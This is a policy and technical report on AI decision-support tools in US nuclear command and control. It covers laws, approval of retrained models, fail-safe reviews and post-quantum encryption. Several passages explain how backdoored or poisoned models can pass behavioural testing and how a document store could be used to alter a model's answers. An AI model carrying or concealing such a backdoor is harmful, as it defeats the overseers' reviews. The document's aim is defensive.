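In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held an unclassified workshop for 30 people from government, universities, research institutes and funders. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the attendees knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to expand AI in NC3. They also knew of no agreed way to compare an AI tool with a change of doctrine or a simpler upgrade that might give leaders the same extra time to decide.

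Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 was already law when the workshop met, so the think tank's summary goes a little too far in adding that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain AI in NC3. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, calls it the first US policy on AI in NC3. But the section is a statement of policy and includes no test for compliance. Its three examples of what AI should not compromise do not cover a falsified display. They are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision.

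The workshop was unclassified, so there may have been a secret process that the attendees did not know about or could not mention. But some of them worked in the executive branch or for Congress, so their answer is more informative than outsiders' guesses.

The attendees suggested some informal criteria. They were least worried about AI in tasks with low stakes, clear measures of success, real data to learn from and people who can check the results without time pressure. Predicting when equipment will need maintenance meets all of these, because a part either fails or does not. They put planning, targeting and decision support in the higher-risk group, and singled out predicting an adversary's behaviour as a risky form of decision support. A digital twin that models how a foreign leader would react to a threat does badly on nearly every criterion, although its users would at least have time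 to check its results in a planning exercise.

Since the workshop, Congress and the White House have done more about military AI in general than about AI in NC3. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025) records that the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for a report, due by the end of 2025, on its plans to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. Such a report would not by itself set a standard for approving or rejecting a tool. In September 2026, 19 months after the workshop, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI was entering nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it.

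### Duties specific to nuclear command

The most direct legal duty applies to the command system as a whole. Section 499 of Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code requires the commanders of STRATCOM and of US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, to jointly assess the cyber resiliency of the nuclear command and control system at least once a year. Resiliency here means the ability to keep intruders out, keep working during an attack and recover afterwards.

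Later laws, printed as notes to section 499 of the U.S. Code title, require the Pentagon to act on the results. By October 2021 the defence secretary had to send Congress a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations. The secretary also had to decide who defends the system against cyberattack, which teams and sensors they use, and who checks that the work gets done.

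Congress then ordered a team of senior officers from the services, STRATCOM, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Information Systems Agency to improve the cyber defence of NC3. The team will disband on 31 October 2028 unless the secretary extends it. The team's design must use zero trust, which means the network checks every access request, even from users and devices already inside it. The design must also draw on telemetry, the records that computers and networks continuously produce of their own activity, and let defenders investigate and repair a suspected breach quickly.

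These measures would help protect a decision-support model. Under zero trust, an analyst with permission to read a twin's warnings would need separate permission to open its query logs. Telemetry might show an administrator copying the weights at night. But these measures only check who is acting and what their computers are doing, so they cannot be used to detect a forged report filed by an authorised officer or a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier delivered it.

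It is also unclear which programmes the nuclear duties cover. The Federation of American Scientists describes training, simulation, wargaming and some intelligence work as "NC3 adjacent", and thinks these programmes might be ready for AI, including language models, before the command system. A digital twin for exploring past and hypothetical crises would fit that description. If the Pentagon treated it as a training tool, the annual assessment might not cover it, even though it could contain sensitive details of the command network. A safer rule would classify the tool by what it stores and who relies on it, regardless of which office runs it.

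The rules of the NC3 certification process that Hays describes are classified, so outsiders also cannot tell whether certifiers would treat a retrained model as a new product.

### AI security rules for the whole Pentagon

Congress dealt with AI security more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1512, which requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI and machine-learning systems used within the Pentagon. The policy must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions). Because the section covers "all" AI systems, it should apply to those in NC3.

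The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed six months later, on 5 June, binds US agencies that do national security work. It requires several documents that would apply to a nuclear decision-support model, though it never mentions nuclear weapons. The table gives the deadlines under both measures. The exact dates for the first policy and the White House documents are calculated from the periods allowed.

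| Document | Ordered by | Due | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon policy on AI cybersecurity | Section 1512 | 16 June 2026 | Measures against poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access |
| Report to accompany that policy | Section 1512 | 31 August 2026 | Threats to AI systems and the measures against them |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | White House | 3 September 2026 | Rules for governing AI use, putting the policy into practice and reporting |
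| Classified annex | White House | 3 September 2026 | Sensitive national security issues |
| Baseline AI security practices | White House | 3 October 2026 | A common minimum for national security agencies |
| Standard test methods | White House | 3 October 2026 | Ways to evaluate high-security AI systems and confirm that they still conform |
| Framework for assessing AI models | Fiscal 2026 act | June 2027 | Performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and ethical principles |

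AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the 180-day deadline for the first policy and the August date for the report. These dates do not show whether the agencies met them. The public may not see the results, because White House officials review the baseline practices and test methods before publication, and the test methods may be classified. If specific rules for AI in NC3 exist, they could plausibly be in the classified annex.

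The last row comes closest to the metrics that the workshop found missing. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the framework will guide how the whole department develops and buys AI models. Because it will have to serve personnel offices and logistics depots as well as missile-warning staff, it may be too loose for the most dangerous use.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a decision-support model, this would rule out a supplier's remote "off" switch and unannounced automatic updates. A contract can deter a company from making such changes, but agencies would need other means to stop someone who has stolen the company's credentials.

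The memorandum also orders agencies to seek voluntary partnerships with AI companies to protect advanced models. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, and joint exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. This matters for NC3 because an intruder could alter or copy a commercial model before the government receives it.

Other parts of the memorandum encourage agencies to adopt AI faster and more widely. Agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing so that the newest models from several suppliers reach users quickly, and to start data and model exchanges that staff can reach from several separate secure networks. The benefits may outweigh the risks for most military work, but in NC3, faster adoption leaves less time to test a model, and wider exchange gives more people a chance to copy or alter it.

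The memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. According to WilmerHale, that directive had led to a risk framework that listed prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI use. The people responsible therefore know the mission and have clearance, but they also want the tool and have a schedule to meet.

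### Rules for suppliers and their software

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The Pentagon must write the framework into its procurement rules and into the scheme under which defence contractors show that they meet cybersecurity standards. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the aim is to bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Until the Pentagon completes those steps, the section does not bind the company that trains a model.

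AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must tailor the requirements by weighing their costs against their benefits. This is harder to do for a nuclear warning tool than for invoice-sorting software, because nobody can confidently estimate how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of a mistaken launch, and the harm from one would be enormous. Two careful officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether an expensive safeguard is worthwhile.

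A newer instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026 and governs how the Pentagon builds and maintains software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it covers national security systems and requires a list of the components in each piece of software. Staff must assess components from outside suppliers for security, trustworthiness of source and possible foreign influence. They must also treat the automated systems that build and deliver updates as critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly. These requirements address the risk from shared code that the *GPUBreach* experiment illustrated. Officials could use a component list to identify which of their tools used a compromised library, though the list would not reveal a change made while the program was running.

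MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and give it the same kind of review as code that people write. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

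The instruction also gives force to the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI tools that were developed under the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not share the government's data and prompts or use them to train models for outsiders.

These safeguards mainly cover AI used to write and test software. For example, the required record of datasets concerns the model that helped a programmer, so a team could meet that requirement without recording which intelligence reports were used to train the decision-support model. A nuclear programme would need a similar record for its decision-support model, with the source, date and approval of each training set.

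### Why retraining strains the approval of changes

Most security regimes require someone to approve changes before they take effect. With conventional software, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line. If a programmer lowers an alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the reviewer sees the two numbers and asks for a reason.

Retraining can slightly alter millions or billions of a model's weights, and no reviewer can tell from the new weights what the model has learned. The file's hash will change whether or not the new training data was poisoned. The reviewer has to judge the new version by its behaviour, but a model can behave normally and still contain a backdoor, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

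Random testing can easily miss a rare backdoor. If a backdoor affects one in 10,000 of the situations a model might face, a reviewer who tries 1,000 situations at random has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and would need to try about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the model's answer was wrong, which is difficult when the question is how a foreign government would react to a blockade.

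Frequent retraining also creates a queue for review. If staff retrain a twin every week and a full review takes four weeks, the approved version will always be at least four weeks out of date, with about four newer versions under review. In a crisis, when recent information matters most, officials would be tempted to use a version that nobody had finished checking.

The Pentagon generally handles frequent change by testing continuously. Its new software instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that deliver updates. Automated tests work well when they have known right answers, such as the predicted landing point of a recorded missile flight, but there are few such answers for testing a model of nuclear escalation.

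A twin's behaviour can also change without retraining. If it searches a document store, one new report may change its answer. The White House memorandum requires government approval for a material modification but does not define "material modification". If every new document counted as one, a twin that took in 500 reports a day would need 500 daily approvals, but if none did, an attacker could use the store to alter the twin's answers without triggering a review.

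Officials could set limits on updates in advance by freezing the weights for several months and allowing daily additions to the document store only from approved sources. Each night, the tool would answer a fixed set of scenarios, and any large shift in its answers would stop the update until a person found the cause. Staff would keep the last fully reviewed version ready for use. The nightly test would catch abrupt changes better than gradual ones, so reviewers should also compare each version with one from a year earlier.

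### What testing has revealed

Very little about the results of NC3 cyber testing is public. Breaking Defense (2020) reported in December that a classified NC3 assessment had alarmed Congress, which responded by demanding the plan due in October 2021. A Senate Armed Services Committee spokesperson declined to discuss the assessment because it was classified. STRATCOM said it could not comment, and other knowledgeable people also refused. Breaking Defense could point only to hints in a 2019 cyber resiliency report from the Pentagon's test office.

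The demand for a schedule and resources suggests that the assessment found problems too large for routine maintenance to fix. It does not show which parts were weak or whether an attacker could have exploited them. The assessment also predates the current interest in language models, so it is little help in judging how well NC3 would protect one.

Exercises may provide another kind of evidence. The U.S. Code requires STRATCOM to report on its annual strategic deterrence exercise within 30 days and to describe any deficiencies found in NC3 or in senior leaders' decision-making. The defence secretary must then send Congress an unedited copy. If officials used a decision-support model in the exercise, its failures should appear in the report. However, the law does not require anyone to tamper with the model during the exercise, and officials might not notice a plausible but biased estimate.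 Organisers could test this by giving one group an altered version of the model and seeing whether anyone noticed.

The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing may shrink as its use of AI grows. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut its operational test office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Such testing needs specialists who can act as skilled attackers, and the office would struggle to do it with a third of its former funding. The White House memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security uses, but only if Congress funds it.

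### What the fiscal 2027 bills would change

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 could add to these rules. Committees in both chambers approved drafts in June 2026, but Congress had not agreed on a final version by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A decision-support model does not make that decision, so the ban would not apply to it. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which is closer to what tools that compare strike options do. The Senate committee did not include the targeting ban in its draft.

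The draft also requires autonomous weapons and military AI to have human supervision, a way to intervene or shut the system down, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. Similar records for a warning assessment would help investigators find out whether someone had tampered with it. If the records were short enough to read in a few minutes, an official might also use them during an alert to see which reports had raised the estimate.

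Both chambers want the Pentagon to collect information about AI failures. The Senate draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a House programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Near misses are valuable because the field has so few real events to learn from. But staff can report only what they notice, so a repository would probably contain many crashes and few cases of subtle bias. Details of NC3 failures would also be highly sensitive, so the Pentagon would have to protect the repository as carefully as the systems it describes.

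The House draft would also speed up the security authorisation and deployment of AI models on the Pentagon's department-wide AI platforms. A model approved there for office work would still need a separate review before use in NC3, because officials would rely on it for different decisions and different adversaries would want to attack it.

### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It is broader than the annual section 499 assessment, in which the commanders responsible for the forces and their cyber defence report on cyber resiliency. Independent reviewers could examine a whole chain of events, including one in which a tool worked as designed but led officials to mistake an exercise for an attack.

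Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that experts can adequately test a technology before using it. She also points out that AI affects many connected systems at once, whereas reviewers are used to examining separate pieces of hardware. A useful review team would need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations, because the companies that build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

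The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to first find out where and how they already use AI. This is hard because AI output can reach a president indirectly, for example when an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages and an analyst copies the summary into a warning report. A review limited to equipment labelled "NC3" would miss this use. Reviewers could instead choose a few facts that would matter in a launch decision and trace each back to its source, noting every program that had altered or summarised it.

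Reviews by outsiders are periodic, while a model may change every week, so their findings could soon be out of date unless major changes triggered a new review. Reviewers also need access to some of a government's most closely guarded secrets, which restricts who can serve and how much they can publish. A government that appoints the reviewers, controls their access and keeps their report secret could weaken their independence without openly interfering. Even so, a secret review could find errors that the system's operators had learned to overlook.

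Governments can also assess themselves using the European Leadership Network's Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework. A self-assessment is easier to arrange than an external one because no outsider needs access, but it depends on officials being willing to record their own failings. Governments do not have to use the framework or act on the results.

### Commitments outside the United States

The main public commitments by other nuclear powers concern human control, not cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists reports that four of the five major nuclear-weapon states have agreed to political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. The states have not agreed on what this means in practice, or on how much AI could contribute to a decision before human control became a formality. None of these statements gives technical guidance on protecting a model's weights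 or checking its training data.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes detailed advice for people who design and run AI systems, including the warning about prompt injection described earlier. This advice is general and does not show what the British government requires inside its own nuclear command. In all nuclear-armed states, the most important rules are likely to be secret, as the American certification rules are.

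Secrecy protects the details of a defence but leaves rival states guessing. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that states would assume the worst about one another's use of AI, and might even believe that a rival had connected automated launches to its early-warning system. Governments could reduce such suspicion, without revealing how any particular system works, by publishing the principles they apply. These might include a requirement that officials receive each sensor's report independently of any AI model, or a ban on changing a warning tool without human approval. Other states could do little to verify these claims, but their diplomats could at least ask about specific rules. The Senate's draft bill would require a Pentagon briefing on efforts to engage Russia and China in reducing nuclear and space risks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027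 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). Talks of that kind could include rules for AI.

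## Encrypting a networked twin

A networked twin receives data and updates continuously over a protected network. An adversary may be able to record the signals that carry its intelligence, so it depends more heavily on encryption than an isolated model does.

No government has published the design of such a network for nuclear use. The account below follows a hypothetical report through a plausible design, based on American guidance for other national security systems and on how commercial equipment works.

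### The path of one report

Suppose a sensor station detects three of a rival's missile submarines leaving port, and its staff send a report to the twin. A hardware encryptor at the edge of the station scrambles the report before it leaves by cable, radio or satellite, and a matching device at the twin's site unscrambles it. The Pentagon uses "high assurance" encryptors, which the NSA must certify, for its most sensitive links. The Pentagon's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) explains that these devices depend on the NSA's Key Management Infrastructure, the system that produces their keys.

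Inside the twin's site, the report passes between several computers over connections usually protected with TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing. The report then goes into an encrypted document store. When an official asks about naval movements, the twin decrypts the report into memory, the model reads it, and the answer crosses another encrypted connection to the official's screen.

| Where the report is | What encrypts it | Who holds the keys | Where it is readable |
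|---|---|---|---|
| On the link from the station | A hardware encryptor at each end | The NSA produces them and custodians at both sites load them | Inside the station and behind the receiving encryptor |
| Between computers at the twin's site | TLS | The two computers, for one session | In the programs at each end |
| In the document store | Disk or database encryption | A key server run by the twin's operators | To any program or administrator that the server trusts |
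| In the model's memory | Usually nothing, unless the processor encrypts memory | The processor, if it has this feature | To the model, and often to the operating system |
| On the way to the official | TLS or a second pair of encryptors | The twin's server and the official's device | On the screen |

In this design, the twin's storage administrators never hold the key to the station's link, and the station never holds the storage key, so stealing one key exposes data on only part of the path. Data is most exposed on the computer that runs the model, where the report, the official's question and the answer are all readable at the same time.

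A networked twin uses both symmetric and public-key encryption. Symmetric encryption uses a single secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast, so it encrypts most of the data at every stage, but both ends must already have the same key. Public-key methods let two computers agree on that key over an open network. In a typical exchange, the receiver publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key. The sender uses the public key to encrypt a new secret, which only the private key can decrypt, and both sides derive the symmetric key from that secret.

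A quantum computer mainly threatens the public-key step. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main public-key methods in use, rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve with Shor's algorithm. Symmetric encryption is much less vulnerable, because the best general quantum attack on a 256-bit key would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far more than any foreseeable machine could perform.

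An adversary can therefore record the submarine report today, along with the key exchange that preceded it. A future quantum computer would break the exchange and recover the symmetric key needed to decrypt the report. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA claims that hostile actors already do it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

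Public-key methods also prove identity. A rival who could break them might pose as an authorised user, or forge the signature on a software update to install malware. Pogrebna and colleagues add that doubt about whether nuclear orders were authentic could paralyse leaders in a crisis, even if nobody had forged one.

### Two meanings of "quantum-secured"

The "quantum-secured encryption" that Pogrebna and colleagues ask for is probably post-quantum cryptography, which replaces RSA and elliptic curves with other mathematical methods. But the phrase could also mean quantum key distribution (QKD), which delivers keys by encoding random bits in single photons. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, so the sender and receiver compare a sample of their bits and discard the key if they find too many errors. Otherwise, they use the key for ordinary symmetric encryption.

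The Pentagon's strategy rules out QKD in an American twin, whether for protecting confidentiality, proving identity or distributing keys. The strategy treats "quantum secure" as another term for post-quantum cryptography (PQC), and a department official quoted in FedTech's *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping* (2026) describes it as "focused entirely on PQC".

The NSA sets out its objections to QKD in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. It does not recommend QKD for national security systems, and does not expect to approve any QKD product for them, unless engineers overcome five limitations:

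1. QKD delivers keys but cannot prove who sent them. The two ends still need public-key cryptography or keys placed in advance to be sure that they are talking to each other.
2. It needs dedicated fibre or special transmitters, so operators cannot add it through a software update or easily patch it.
3. Long routes often need relay stations that handle the keys, and each station gives an insider another opportunity.
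4. Real equipment falls short of the perfect devices in the theory, and researchers have broken commercial QKD systems through flaws in the hardware.
5. Because QKD reacts to eavesdropping by throwing keys away, an attacker can shut down a link merely by disturbing it.

The last objection is especially serious for warning tools, because an adversary who could not read the reports might still cut off the twin's supply of keys during a crisis, when an outage is most dangerous. Dedicated fibre also cannot reach an airborne command post. QKD would suit a link between two fixed headquarters better, but couriers can also deliver keys most easily to those sites.

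Other governments take a different view. HEQA Security's *Why the NIST & NSA's Stance on Quantum Cryptography is Wrong*, a rebuttal from a QKD vendor, points out that Russia and several other countries and regions treat QKD as essential to their plans. In 2017, China opened a QKD line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai, with relay stations along the route. Requiring "quantum-secured" twins in every nuclear-armed state could therefore produce quite different systems, so diplomats would need to specify which technology they meant.

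### The NSA's approved algorithms

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is the NSA's list of approved methods for national security systems that use publicly standardised encryption. The same settings apply at every level of classification. High-grade government equipment follows separate guidance. A nuclear twin would probably use both kinds of encryption, with high-grade encryptors on its long-distance links and commercial software on its servers. The table follows NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024).

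| Algorithm | What it does | Required version |
|---|---|---|
| AES | Encrypts data with a shared secret key | 256-bit keys |
| ML-KEM | Lets two computers agree on a secret key | ML-KEM-1024 |
| ML-DSA | Produces digital signatures for any purpose | ML-DSA-87 |
| SHA-2 | Produces hashes | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
| LMS and XMSS | Sign software and firmware only | Any version in the federal standard |
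| SHA-3 | Hashes for checks inside hardware only | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 |

Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, has its own entry because its signature checks often cannot be changed after manufacture. A server built to accept an old type of signature may accept it for its entire service life. LMS and XMSS are also older and better studied than ML-DSA, but the signer must track which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

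The timetable comes from a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems, the body that sets rules for these systems:

- From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- By 31 December 2030, owners must phase out equipment and services that cannot support it.
- By 31 December 2031, systems must use the CNSA 2.0 algorithms.

Each date applies "unless otherwise noted". Stern (2026) gives the same three years in conference slides from March. The Pentagon's strategy applies the 2030 and 2031 deadlines to all Pentagon systems, including those not classed as national security systems.

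On 2 December 2026, 30 days before the first deadline, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Its advisory tells organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use, decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch, and move TLS connections to version 1.3 with approved settings (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA also wants buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

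An office that bought servers for a twin in December 2026 could avoid the January rule, but it might have to replace them within four years. A buyer in January who asked only whether a product "supports" CNSA 2.0 would also be taking a risk, because many devices will support both old and new methods during the transition, and an attacker or a badly configured firewall may make two computers fall back to the old ones. The NSA expects owners first to set equipment to prefer the new algorithms and later to refuse anything else. A twin has relatively few connections, so its operators could refuse the old methods from the start.

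The Pentagon counts a chain of systems as quantum-resistant only if no part of it, including storage and the supply chain, relies on a vulnerable method to protect critical data. A single old radio link between the station and the twin would be enough to let an adversary obtain a readable copy of the submarine report later, even if the rest of the path were secure.

### New doubts about lattice methods

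ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on such problems, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of them faster than known methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's statements in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic still ranks both standards among the strongest available, though it is less confident that structured lattices, the efficient kind both use, will remain secure in the long run.

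According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Delaying the move because of the attack would leave the twin relying on weaker encryption.

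The finding does expose a gap in the NSA's list. ML-KEM, the only approved method for agreeing on a key, relies on lattices, and in 2024 the NSA had no plans to add another method. A break in lattice methods would not affect symmetric encryption or firmware signatures, because AES, the hash functions, LMS and XMSS do not use lattices.

The panel's advice also conflicts with the NSA's on hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker must break both. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel favours hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, while the NSA tells owners not to use them in mission systems unless it makes an exception. The NSA reasons that hybrids are more complicated, and that faulty implementation or configuration causes more security failures than broken mathematics does.

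The NSA's argument is strong for a department with millions of devices that must all work together, but weaker for a nuclear twin, which has few links and can afford expert engineers. However, the usual hybrid, which pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, would help if somebody broke lattices with an ordinary computer but not against a quantum attack like the one Anthropic described, because any machine able to run that attack could also break the elliptic curve. Protection against both would require pairing ML-KEM with a post-quantum method that does not use lattices, and the NSA has approved none for this job.

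### Keys delivered in advance

The oldest solution avoids public-key methods. Staff place the same secret key at both ends of a link beforehand, by courier or through a secure system, so an attacker with a quantum computer has no key exchange to break. In 2024 the NSA considered such pre-shared keys a better short-term solution than unvalidated post-quantum products.

The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is stricter. Outside high assurance equipment, it does not count pre-shared keys as fully quantum-resistant. Offices may not buy new commercial products that rely on them for quantum resistance, and must generally phase out existing ones by the end of 2030. High assurance devices that receive their keys through the NSA's infrastructure may continue to use them. The sensor station's long-distance link could therefore use pre-shared keys, but an ordinary commercial connection inside the twin's site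 could not rely on them for quantum resistance.

The strategy warns against giving more people or machines access to keys and against keeping keys in use for longer, and pre-shared keys can lead to both. If every pair of sites needs its own key, 10 sites need 45 keys, but 100 sites need 4,950, and staff must deliver, store, replace and destroy each one. A thief who copies a key can read everything the two sites encrypt directly with it until they change it, including traffic recorded before the theft. A modern key exchange limits the damage by creating a fresh secret for each session.

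Poor key management can also make a twin unavailable. If a key server fails or a digital certificate expires, computers may be unable to connect even without an attack. A warning tool therefore needs a spare key server and a tested procedure for restoring access within minutes, but an insider could use either to gain access.

### How long a report stays at risk

Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that a quantum computer with 20 million imperfect qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) would take about eight hours to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week. The reduction came from better methods for using the machine, so how soon RSA can be broken depends on progress in algorithms as well as hardware. The quantum computers operating in 2025 were far too small to run such a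 calculation.

The NSA does not claim to know when a suitable machine will exist and notes that experts disagree widely. Even so, a 2026 executive order moved the federal government's deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, and Google has set itself a target of 2029.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether quantum computers threaten a system's secrets. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to finish moving to new encryption, and *z* the years until an adversary has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, the adversary will be able to read some information that must still be secret.

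Suppose the submarine report must stay secret for 25 years because it reveals how the station detected the submarines. If migration runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2031, then *x* = 25, *y* = 5 and *x* + *y* = 30. The last report sent with the old encryption must stay secret until the end of 2056, so all the reports are safe only if no such machine exists before 2057.

| Machine exists from January | *z* | Report sent in January 2027 becomes readable | Report sent at the end of 2031 becomes readable |
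|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 5 | 20 years too early | 25 years too early |
| 2037 | 10 | 15 years too early | 20 years too early |
| 2047 | 20 | 5 years too early | 10 years too early |
| 2057 | 30 | After its secrecy ends | As its secrecy ends |

The result depends far more on *x* than on *y*. Finishing the migration in two years instead of five would lower the total only from 30 to 27, and a machine built in 2037 would still expose the early reports. But the faster migration would expose fewer reports, because a station that sends 20 a day would send 14,600 with the old encryption in two years and 36,500 in five. No later upgrade can protect a report that an adversary has already recorded, so operators should first upgrade the links that carry the longest-lived secrets. Links that carry only reports that lose their value within a month could be upgraded later.

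Mosca's test assumes that the adversary intercepted the report and kept it. Tapping a fibre inside a guarded base is difficult, but anyone within range of a radio or satellite link can record its signals. Radio and satellite links therefore deserve priority, even if they carry less traffic.

Signatures can be forged only once a quantum computer capable of breaking them exists. One built in 2037 could forge an update that year for any device that still accepted the old signatures. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the NSA's phrase for this threat, "trust now, exploit later". The relevant period for signatures is therefore the equipment's service life, which in nuclear command can run to decades.

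### Encrypting data while the model uses it

While the model is using the decrypted submarine report, a malicious administrator, or malware that controls the operating system, can copy it from memory. Confidential computing keeps the data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the processor. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the processor, including one that leads back to the manufacturer's own certificate.
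2. The twin's software starts in a protected area of memory. The processor records a hash of that software and creates a memory key that never leaves the chip.
3. The processor encrypts everything it sends from this area to the memory chips, and decrypts it on return.
4. Before releasing any secrets, the twin's key server sends the processor a fresh random number.
5. The processor replies with an attestation, a signed statement containing the random number, the software's hash and the version of its own firmware.
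6. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the one its operators approved. If both match, it sends the keys for the weights and intelligence in a form that only the protected area can open.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation. If somebody altered the software before it started, the hash would differ and the key server would not release the keys. For a large model, a graphics processor with similar protection must go through its own attestation, because it will hold most of the weights.

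Confidential computing first became popular with cloud customers who did not fully trust the company hosting their data. A nuclear ministry would probably own its machines, so the technology would mainly protect it from its own administrators and from malware. The ministry would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because the protection depends on keys built into the chip. Intel's and AMD's server processors in 2025 still signed attestations with elliptic-curve methods, which CNSA 2.0 replaces, so a buyer in 2027 would need newer hardware or an exception.

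Academic teams published several physical attacks on these products in autumn 2025. The first, Battering RAM, used a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. It defeated the protection in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP by secretly redirecting memory traffic. WireTap, also on DDR4, instead observed the traffic and recovered an attestation key from an Intel SGX server. TEE.fail extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It recovered secrets from Intel's and AMD's latest protected systems and used stolen keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

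These attacks required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it leaves the customer responsible for guarding against anyone who can open the machine. For a nuclear command building, that person might be a maintenance contractor or someone who handled the server during delivery.

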